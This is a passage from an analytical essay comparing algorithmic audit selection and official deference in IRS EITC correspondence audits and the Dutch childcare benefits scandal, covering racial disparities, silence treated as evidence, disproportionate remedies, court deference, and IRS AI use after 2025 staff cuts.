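An audit rate based on probabilities can be too high or too low, so the researchers used two estimates with opposite errors. The first weights each return by the probability that the taxpayer is Black, so the one above counts as 77 per cent of a Black taxpayer's return. Because this mixes the groups, it understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same predicted probability. The second is the slope of a regression of audits on that probability. It overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names or addresses face more audits for some other reason, such as poverty.

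To check whether the errors ran in these directions, the researchers matched tax returns to about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. The errors did run in these directions, both for all taxpayers and for those claiming the EITC, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The lower estimate put the audit rate at 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for everyone else. Across both estimates, Black taxpayers faced audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The researchers found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018, and with other ways of estimating race.

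Roughly 70 per cent of the gap came from differences between Black and other taxpayers who claimed the EITC, according to the study's main breakdown, though other methods put that share anywhere from 32 to 83 per cent. About a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown arose because more Black taxpayers claim the EITC. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependants, where the audit rate for Black men was more than four percentage points above the rate for other men.

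#### What the selection was trying to find

At every level of underreported tax, the researchers estimated a higher audit rate for Black claimants than for others, so the gap was not simply due to Black claimants owing more. To find the reason, they simulated different ways of selecting EITC returns for audit, using the EITC returns among the 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, for which the correct tax was known. Some simulations selected returns based on the actual errors, and others based on errors predicted from information available before an audit. All selected the same share of EITC returns as the IRS did.

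| Basis for selecting EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Whether Black claimants are audited more or less often than others depends on what the selection system targets. The Dependent Database targets refundable credits that people should not have received. A system that targeted the most unpaid tax, from any source, would audit Black claimants less often.

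Which returns a system flags first depends on whether it ranks them by overclaimed credits or by total unpaid tax. In one invented example, a mother claims a child who lived mostly with his father and receives $4,000 too much in credits. In another, a plumber earns $90,000 but reports $20,000, which avoids $15,000 in tax and makes him appear to qualify for a $500 credit. The mother ranks first by overclaimed credits, but the plumber ranks far ahead of her by total unpaid tax. Among EITC claimants, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that errors about children were more common on Black taxpayers' returns, while the people hiding the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The higher rate of errors about children is probably due in part to rules that generally prevent an unmarried partner from claiming the other partner's child.

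The target explains only part of the disparity. If the IRS had perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, it would audit Black claimants at 1.9 times the rate of others. When a model predicted the overclaims, the ratio rose to 2.6, and in the IRS's actual selection it was 2.9. The difference suggests that the available data predict errors less well for Black claimants. Missing or outdated records of where a child lives, as in Marcus's case, are one likely cause.

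Selecting returns by predicted total unpaid tax would also raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345. An EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 to audit, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns, and these business returns would rise from 3 to 93 per cent of those selected. With the same staff, the IRS could audit fewer people, though it would find more unpaid tax in each case. Choosing the cheaper audits is therefore a policy decision with a racial effect, even though the software does not use race.

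Correspondence audits are cheap, but they may cost more than they seem to. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that taxpayers generally report more accurately after a face-to-face audit, but sometimes less accurately after a correspondence audit. An agency that counts only the cost of the audit and the refund it withholds would miss this effect.

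#### The response of the IRS

The IRS began its own research in January 2023 and presented interim results that June. According to GAO, its researchers confirmed the disparity and named two possible sources in the selection process: incomplete data on relationships and residence, and outdated models. They also found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply to the agency's letters. IRS officials added that missing replies exaggerated the rate of wrong claims about as much for Black taxpayers as for others.

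The agency said it would conduct fewer correspondence audits of the EITC and certain other credits, and it accepted all six of GAO's recommendations in 2024. Progress since then seems slow. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out only two of the 16 recommendations in this and two other GAO reports. The new scoring model may also repeat part of the problem, because it selected many defaults in the pilot and Black taxpayers had a lower response rate.

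### Bans and penalties

Refusing a credit for one year is not a penalty, but the IRS can also ban a taxpayer from claiming the EITC for two years if it finds that she claimed it through reckless or intentional disregard of the rules, or for ten years if it finds fraud. The ban applies even if she qualifies for the credit in those years. If Marcus's circumstances stayed the same, a two-year ban would increase his total loss from $3,000 to $9,000.

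A ban legally depends on the taxpayer's state of mind, as the Dutch label of intent or gross negligence was supposed to. A wrong claim does not prove recklessness, because Marcus might believe in good faith that he qualifies in a year when his niece in fact spent seven months with her mother. A missing reply is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what he knew when he filed. An examiner therefore needs other evidence before imposing a ban, such as an earlier letter explaining the same rule to him, and should consider whether he received and understood it.

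TIGTA (2020) examined whether the IRS was doing enough to deter people from repeatedly claiming credits they were not entitled to. Besides the bans, Congress had authorized a penalty for erroneous refund claims and required people who had been refused a credit to prove their eligibility before receiving it again. TIGTA had earlier found that the IRS did not always enforce that requirement. The IRS was thus also under pressure from its overseers to use sanctions more fully, which would give a manager some reason to treat a second refused claim as proof of disregard of the rules.

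For most tax penalties, section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code also requires written approval from the immediate supervisor of the person who first proposes the penalty. The exceptions include any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

The exemption from supervisory approval makes sense for a penalty that follows from a date and an amount, but it is harder to defend for one that is supposed to reflect a taxpayer's conduct. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), a couple had not answered the letters in a correspondence audit, and the software added a penalty for a substantial understatement of tax with no examiner involved. The Tax Court held that no supervisor had to approve the penalty, though one would have had to if an official had proposed it.

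### Notices, courts and the Taxpayer Advocate

The notice of deficiency gives the taxpayer a strong formal right to contest the tax before paying it. She normally has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, and the IRS cannot collect the disputed tax while the case is pending. Before going to court, she can take the dispute to the IRS Independent Office of Appeals, whose staff are separate from the examiners.

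The right to a hearing before paying is worth less to an EITC claimant whose refund the IRS has frozen, because the agency already has the money. A claimant with a frozen $3,000 refund has to live without it until the case is over, even if he goes to court. A taxpayer whose audit begins after she receives her refund keeps the money while she contests the audit.

In fiscal year 2022, only 1,223 taxpayers petitioned the court, about one for every 210 of the nearly 260,000 EITC audits closed. This low rate does not show that the other decisions were right, because most people who had not answered the first letter were unlikely to respond to a legal notice.

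Some evidence suggests that those who did go to court had good cases. *Study of Tax Court Cases in Which the IRS Conceded* (MacNabb, 2012) examined petitions in which the IRS accepted that the taxpayer was entitled to the credit. Fear of losing on a doubtful point of law was rarely the reason the agency conceded. Almost a fifth of the cases involved two people claiming the same child, where the documents can take longer to gather. The study covered only conceded cases, so it gives no rate of wrongful refusals, but it confirms that some people had to petition a court for a credit that the IRS later accepted was theirs.

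People who miss the deadline can send the IRS new documents and ask it to reconsider the audit. If their income is low enough, they can also get free representation from a Low Income Taxpayer Clinic, which is independent of the IRS. The Taxpayer Advocate Service takes cases in which the IRS has caused hardship or IRS procedures have failed. In fiscal year 2012 it received 219,666 cases of all kinds and obtained relief in 76.9 per cent of those it closed, according to its *Case Advocacy*. The high rate partly reflects which cases people brought and the service accepted. Taxpayers have to seek out all of these forms of help themselves, so they do little for someone who never understood that she was under audit.

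### Staff losses and AI since 2025

Between January 2025 and January 2026, 31,273 IRS employees, about 30 per cent of the total, left or accepted an offer to leave. They included a third of the revenue agents, who conduct the more complex audits, and 32 per cent of the tax examiners. The agency later hired about 2,000 people, which made the net reduction 28 per cent, according to TIGTA figures in Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*.

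The cuts also reached the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps taxpayers challenge the agency. It shrank from 1,971 to 1,475 employees, a loss of 25 per cent, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *After ‘Smooth’ 2025 Tax Season, Taxpayer Advocate Anticipates Challenges This Year*. The division that audits small businesses and the self-employed lost 38 per cent, and the one that now serves individual taxpayers lost 21 per cent. If the IRS responds by relying more on the $23 audits and less on the $370 ones, it will audit fewer people like the plumber and more people like the mother.

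TIGTA (2025) reported in October that Treasury leaders expect AI to offset some of the losses and help collect more tax. The IRS had 126 uses of AI in development or operation in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 43 concerned compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation.

Most of the compliance tools give a risk score or recommend an audit or investigation, and an official then decides whether to go ahead. GAO found two that act on their own, both concerned with identity theft. One pauses a refund when a thief may have filed the return, and an employee then reviews the risk factors and decides whether to pay. The other keeps or removes the warning on the account of someone previously flagged as at risk. For the rest of the tools, GAO does not say how much an official's decision adds when she has several hundred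 recommendations and little time.

Unlike SRA, the newer models for business returns were trained on current returns and not on the results of past audits, according to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*. This can keep examiners' old habits out of a model, but the agency still needs audit results to check whether the returns it selects are wrong. TIGTA recommended using those results to monitor and refine the models, and to correct "drift", the loss of accuracy when taxpayers' behaviour or the law changes.

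Staff losses make such checks harder. The research office lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and the team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would also produce less data for training and updating models. One said the agency might not use a model for ranking returns because it might no longer have enough examiners to do the audits.

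GAO made eight recommendations, including a plan to replace the missing skills and a requirement to report what each tool achieves. The IRS agreed to all of them, but GAO's website still listed them as open in April 2026. The IRS's first formal progress report was due that autumn. Danny Werfel, the former IRS commissioner, told Money (2026) in May that the agency had begun to "deploy and scale AI for the purposes of tax enforcement".

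## Institutional features that let officials stop questioning

IRS classifiers and the IRS examiners who conduct audits by letter both receive cases that software has flagged, as Dutch caseworkers did. Only classifiers must always form their own view of a case before acting against someone. They have to find something wrong in a high-scoring return before sending it on for audit, while an examiner can refuse a tax credit because nobody replied to a letter. The table compares the three procedures on six features that affect how easily an official can accept a flag without questioning it.

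| | Dutch benefits service, cases selected by the model | IRS screening of DIF-scored returns | IRS correspondence audits of the EITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer knows about the flag | The application ranks among the riskiest, but she sees no score or reasons | The return scores high, and she has to identify the doubtful items herself | Which condition is in doubt, often the child's relationship or residence |
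| What silence means | The allowance stops, often without the required reminder | Nothing, because nobody has contacted the taxpayer yet | The IRS refuses the credit after a formal notice |
| Size of the remedy | Until late 2019, a small gap could cost a parent the whole childcare allowance | No correction at this stage | The credit for that year, and sometimes a ban on later claims |
| Who can close a case without a correction | The caseworker | The classifier | The examiner, if the documents satisfy her |
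| Comparison with random cases | Some random cases in the training data, but no published comparison of results | Research audits of a statistical sample | The same research audits, but the IRS relies mainly on the no-change rate |
| Money before independent review | Payments stop before anyone reviews an objection | The IRS takes nothing at this stage | In about two-thirds of audits, the IRS has not yet paid the refund |

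The middle column covers only the screening before an audit, so it looks milder than the whole process. A return that a classifier sends forward may still end in an audit by letter.

### What the reviewer knows about the flag

An official who knows why a claim was flagged can check something specific, such as whether Marcus Reed, the invented warehouse worker, lived with his niece. Dutch caseworkers had only the risk ranking, which may be one reason they sometimes asked for complete proof over a long period.

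Knowing why a return was flagged does little for an EITC claimant who never replies, because the examiner then has no evidence to weigh against that reason. Dutch income tax inspectors also worked with a model that gave them no reasons, apparently without comparable harm. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models to check* (2019) reports that this model could not show exactly where a return was wrong, so inspectors had to check the returns in detail by hand. A flag without a reason can therefore make an official read a return more closely, if she has to find the error before she can correct it.

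### What silence means

Officials in the Netherlands and the United States often received no reply. The Dutch benefits service sent 18,306 query letters about childcare applications selected by the model, and in 7,946 cases (43 per cent) the parent sent no documents, according to *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. For rent allowance the share was 42 per cent. In the United States, almost 38 per cent of the EITC audits closed in 2022 ended because the taxpayer never responded. These shares are close even though the selection methods and rules differed, so the lack of replies probably resulted more from sending demanding letters to people on low incomes than from any one model.

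When a parent's failure to reply counts against them, an official can correct the case without deciding whether the model was right to flag it. Caseworkers stopped 10,181 childcare allowances that the model had selected, and in 6,699 of these cases they had sent a query letter but no reminder. Some of these parents may have replied in full and needed no reminder. The others lost their allowances regardless of how much the caseworker trusted the model.

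Silence was also poor evidence that a family had no claim. Of the 26,054 selected childcare applications, 10,181 ended in a stopped allowance and 15,873 did not. Parents later received a final award above zero for the same year on 18,832 of the selected applications, so at least 2,959 of the stopped allowances, or 29 per cent, were followed by a positive final award. Some of these awards may have covered only the months before the stop, so this is not a count of mistaken decisions. On average, the final award for a selected childcare application came 530 days after the check.

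Claimants' failure to reply explains the number of corrections better than it explains the harm. Rent allowance claimants failed to reply about as often as childcare benefit claimants, and caseworkers stopped 39 per cent of allowances in both groups. But a check lowered the yearly rent allowance by €896 on average, compared with €4,488 for childcare benefit.

### Whether the remedy fits the error

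Officials can also stop checking a file early when the consequence of an error is out of proportion to the error itself. Suppose a caseworker finds the €120 gap on the third page of the file of the Vissers, the invented Dutch couple. The all-or-nothing rule reduces their award to zero whatever the remaining pages show, so she has no need to read them. A proportional rule would require her to keep reading to establish how much the couple did pay.

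The results of the model's selections fit this explanation less well than one might expect. The rule applied only to childcare, yet the average cut was similar for both allowances, at 45 per cent for childcare and 42.5 per cent for rent. Childcare cuts were larger in euros mostly because the allowances were larger, averaging €9,971 before the check, compared with €2,099 for rent. The rule probably did more damage in group investigations and in the settlement after the end of the year, when parents had already spent twelve months of advances.

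Some conditions also do not allow a proportional remedy. If Marcus cannot prove that his niece lived with him for long enough, he loses the whole credit, much as a parent would under the all-or-nothing rule. But how long his niece lived with him matters to the purpose of the credit, whereas a missing €120 is weak evidence of whether a child went to day care.

### Who can close a case without a correction

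Officials in all three procedures can close a case without a correction, and Dutch caseworkers often did. They left 30 per cent of the selected childcare awards unchanged and raised another 7 per cent. Nearly 18 per cent of the EITC audits closed in 2022 ended with no change. The two agencies selected cases and counted results differently, but the figures do not suggest that Dutch officials had unusually little power to clear people.

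The more important difference is that Dutch caseworkers' instructions favoured a correction as long as any doubt remained, whereas a return goes no further if a classifier finds nothing suspicious.

### Whether anyone compares the results with random cases

A high correction rate means little unless officials compare it with the rate among people the software did not select. If caseworkers correct 65 of 100 selected files but would also correct 50 of 100 random ones, the model adds much less than its managers think. The benefits service checked some random applications, but it used them to train the model and published no such comparison. The ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* later listed random samples and control groups among the lessons from the model.

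The lack of a comparison with randomly selected cases helps to explain why caseworkers and managers could go on believing that the selection worked. The experience of the IRS suggests that random audits alone are not enough. It had years of research audits but began its own research into racial disparities only in 2023. Somebody has to use the evidence from such audits and have the authority to change the selection.

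### Whether money moves before an independent review

When an agency holds the money, delay hurts the citizen, not the official. The Dutch service stopped payments when the caseworker made a decision, and its own staff handled any objection. It could also deduct old debts from new allowances. In one case, the highest administrative court found it plausible that the service had withheld €8,265 of a parent's 2014 advance within four months to settle earlier repayment claims.

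Stopping payment could create the evidence for a later debt. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reported that the benefits service reclaimed the 2014 allowance of one family in the CAF 11 group investigation because the family had not paid all its childcare costs. The court found that the family could not pay for September to December because the benefits service had suddenly stopped the allowance. An official who saw only the unpaid invoices would have taken them as confirmation of the original suspicion.

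The US figures are a reason not to give this feature too much weight. Most US taxpayers can go to the Tax Court before they pay, but EITC claimants filed only one petition for every 210 or so audits closed in 2022. In the Netherlands, there was about one appeal for every 280 selections by the model. The right to an early hearing seems to have made little difference to people who had already stopped replying. However, the comparison is not a fair test of that right, because most of the US claimants were waiting for a frozen refund.

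### How the Dutch checks failed

The service should have been able to learn from objections and appeals when its decisions were wrong. Parents and tenants filed about 3,700 objections and 334 appeals after nearly 93,000 selections. For childcare, only about one correction in ten led to an objection, although more than half of the corrections reduced the year's award by over €5,000. The *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* puts the average length of a childcare objection at 118 days and of an appeal at 292 days, so a parent who needed both could expect to wait more than a year. Many parents had not answered the first letter either, but managers may have read the low numbers of objections and appeals as a sign that most people accepted the decisions.

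#### The Council of State

Parents who persisted could reach the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest administrative court for these cases. It approved the all-or-nothing rule in 2011. The Council's own review of these cases, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), distinguishes between parents who had shown no costs, some of their costs, or only part of their own contribution. A court needs no special rule to refuse the allowance to a parent who proves no costs, but the all-or-nothing rule was harsh because it treated the other two groups the same way.

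The court's approval made the rule harder to question inside the service. Officials had adopted the strict reading themselves, but in 2012 they cited the court as their reason for keeping it. In this form of deference, which involved no software, the service could treat the question as settled by the judges, while the judges were accepting the service's own interpretation.

As late as July 2018, the court held that recovering a mother's allowance did not interfere with her right to family life under the European Convention on Human Rights (see the commentary by Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019). She had used after-school care for two daughters in 2014.

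The court changed course in two rulings on 23 October 2019. One reinterpreted the Childcare Act so that parents who had paid part of the costs could keep a proportional allowance. The other, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotated, required the service to weigh a family's interests before recovering money. In that second ruling, the judges explained that they had come to see how severe the consequences were through the large number of recovery cases over the years. But settled case law discourages people from appealing, so a court that waits for cases to accumulate may learn of the harm very late.

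Bart Jan Van Ettekoven, the chair of the judicial division, attributed the original approval to the wording of the law and the abuse of allowances at the time. He conceded that the court had stayed in a "strict groove" for too long and could have helped to correct the failures sooner. He said the judges had regarded the law as mandatory, which left no room for proportionality. This explains their reasoning but does not fully excuse it, because the judges changed course in 2019 without a new law. The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry was harsher, concluding that the administrative courts had known of distressing cases and ignored them.

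A December 2019 decree in the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2019), put the new rule into practice. In its example, a parent who has paid €9,500 of a €10,000 childcare bill keeps an allowance based on the €9,500.

#### The ombudsman and the Palmen memo

The national ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, questioned the treatment of the CAF 11 families two years before the court changed its case law. In August 2017 he published *Geen powerplay maar fairplay* ("No power play but fair play") and asked the government to find a solution for them. An ombudsman's recommendations are not binding. According to Nextens, he had to repeat the request to Menno Snel, then state secretary, in 2019, after the court had ruled on one family's case.

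A warning also came from inside the service in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, then one of its legal specialists, wrote a memo about the CAF 11 investigation. Palmen, who is now the state secretary responsible for the compensation scheme, concluded that the service had acted wrongly and advised it to compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in autumn 2020.

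The memo is evidence against a purely psychological account of the scandal. At least one official had examined the question and put the right answer in writing. The service had no procedure that required a manager to accept her advice or explain to an outsider why he rejected it.

The ministry was still preparing its position two years later. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Notitie n.a.v. uitspraak Raad van State over kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019) informed Snel about a ruling of 24 April in a CAF 11 case. It came with draft answers to a member of parliament who had asked why the service had fought the case up to the Council of State. Officials also advised against looking for a way under existing law to grant the CAF 11 claims, because this would fundamentally affect the childcare allowance system. They were probably right that the problem went beyond one group of parents, but that became a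 reason to keep those parents waiting.

### Tax returns in the same administration

The tax administration also used risk models to choose which tax returns to check. Its older method relied on one or a few characteristics of a return, according to the full Dutch text of the 2019 study by the Algemene Rekenkamer (Court of Audit). The auditors examined two newer models, one for VAT refunds to businesses and the other for the income tax returns of individuals and small and medium-sized businesses.

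The VAT model was relatively simple, but it raised the share of checked returns found to be wrong from 17 to 34 per cent and brought in about €60 million a year. In 1,000 checks, inspectors would trouble 660 businesses with correct returns instead of 830. As in the benefits service, staffing limited the number of checks. Inspectors could examine about 350,000 of the roughly one million potential errors the administration found in tax returns each year.

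An error on a VAT claim had different legal consequences from an error on a childcare benefit claim. Suppose a business claims a VAT refund of €12,000 but has no invoice for €500 of it. The inspector can refuse the €500 and pay the other €11,500. If she is wrong, the business loses €500, and she cannot decide the rest of the claim on the basis of one missing invoice.

Even with the better model, about two in three of the VAT returns that inspectors checked contained no error. Benefits caseworkers corrected about two in three selected applications, partly because papers were missing, so they had more reason to expect a correction. Businesses must also keep accounts and often employ a bookkeeper, which makes an inspector's letter easier to answer.

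The Netherlands Court of Audit found no signs that the two models profiled people unethically or led to more checks on particular groups. This is evidence that a tax authority can rank returns by risk without repeating the benefits scandal. The published results do not cover how inspectors weighed a flag against the contents of a return, so they do not measure deference. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry committee also found no sign that the approach to other kinds of fraud had consequences like those of the benefits scandal.

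The tax models were also biased, because they selected only returns that seemed to declare too little tax and ignored people who had declared too much. This went against the administration's own policy, and the state secretary promised to change it. The benefits service did better here, since its caseworkers raised some of the awards they checked.

### Responsibility for the model as a whole

The benefits service evaluated the risk classification model piece by piece and, as the ministry admitted, reflected too little on its purpose and output as a whole. According to the November 2021 letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, staff first tried to examine the output in 2018, but the service did so properly only in late 2019, when an outside advisory committee asked about it. By then the model had been in use for more than six years.

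This division of work made it easy for caseworkers to assume that the analysts had tested the selection, and for analysts to assume that the caseworkers would catch its mistakes. According to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, when the service built the model it had hardly any experience with such models, no data department, and no adequate structure for professional legal advice. The ministry now wants data specialists and caseworkers to exchange findings regularly, and evaluations to routinely consider citizens' complaints.

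A much older system in the tax administration had even less supervision. From 1998 to 25 May 2018, inspectors used the Risk Analysis Model (RAM) to combine personal data and select taxpayers. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) that the tax administration had processed data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. Its strongest objection was that inspectors could make any risk selection they liked without anyone checking it. Staff could also export the data freely, and the exported files had no security.

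RAM is strong evidence that officials can behave badly even when they know why a case was selected. These inspectors knew the reasons because they had chosen the criteria themselves, so they had little reason to reject a bad one. Caseworkers who could not see the indicators had no way to reject a bad one.

Although the law required it, the tax administration had never reported RAM to its own data protection officer or to the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, so neither could intervene. The regulator considered the violations serious enough for a heavy sanction but imposed none because they had ended more than seven years earlier. It relied on an investigation by the accountancy firm KPMG and did not investigate further because much of the information no longer existed.

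Inspectors made roughly 500,000 selections with RAM over the 20 years, but investigators found the extracts from only 1,170 of them. Sixty-one of these extracts used postcodes, and 14 contained people selected by nationality. Those 14 list 57,304 people, and the tax administration departed from the income tax returns of 3,751 of them. That figure is not a count of the people who suffered discrimination, because staff made some of the extracts for a police investigation or to test the software, and a return can contain a real error whatever led the inspector to it. Because so few extracts remain, most people whom RAM disadvantaged will probably never find out.

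The authority also examined six systems with similar functions that were still in use. None allowed staff to make their own risk selections, but the authority wanted the tax administration to phase out two of them as soon as possible. One of the two was an application that gave 18,000 employees access to almost everything the administration knew about a taxpayer.

### What a comparison of two countries can isolate

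Ranking people by a statistical score was neither sufficient nor necessary to produce ruinous debts. The VAT inspectors used a risk model without such results, and the CAF investigations did similar harm without requiring a score.

Cases from other countries support both points. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) compares the Dutch scandal with three others. In Norway, the welfare agency misapplied European law for years, which led to at least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands and 80 wrongful fraud convictions. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with old tax returns and raised debts automatically, wrongly in about 470,000 people's cases. Michigan's automated system, MiDAS, produced 34,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud. The Norwegian errors came from a misreading of the law, not from a risk model, and in Australia no official reviewed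 the calculation before a debt was raised, so no one could have deferred to it.

Bouwmeester argues that weak control by parliaments and courts helped these failures arise and persist. The Dutch case law fits this argument well. But all of these cases are scandals, so they cannot show how often weak control exists without causing comparable damage. Testing the argument would require studying welfare agencies that had equally weak control but no scandal, or a scandal despite strong control.

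Comparing two countries is not enough to determine which of the six features matters most. The IRS classifier works under several favourable conditions at once, while the officials who check benefit claims by letter work under several unfavourable ones. The table is therefore consistent both with the view that reasons protect citizens and with the view that proportional remedies do. The two populations also differ in income, legal help and what they have to prove.

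Comparisons within one agency are more informative because fewer other factors differ. The Dutch model ranked childcare and rent applications by the same method, and the same supervision teams checked them. Caseworkers stopped the same share of both allowances, so the all-or-nothing rule probably had little influence on how often they stopped one. It may still have affected how thoroughly they read the file before deciding.

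The change of October 2019 could provide a better test. The service stopped running the model a month later, but its separate procedure for checking large childcare allowances appears to have continued until at least the end of 2021. Researchers could compare files from before and after the change. Afterward, caseworkers still knew which cases counted as high risk but no longer had to take the whole allowance over a small gap. If they began to telephone more parents and accept more partial proof, the size of the remedy had probably affected their willingness to ask questions. However, the scandal was in the news throughout those months, so researchers would need a comparison group, such as rent allowance checks, to separate the effect of the new rule from that of the publicity.
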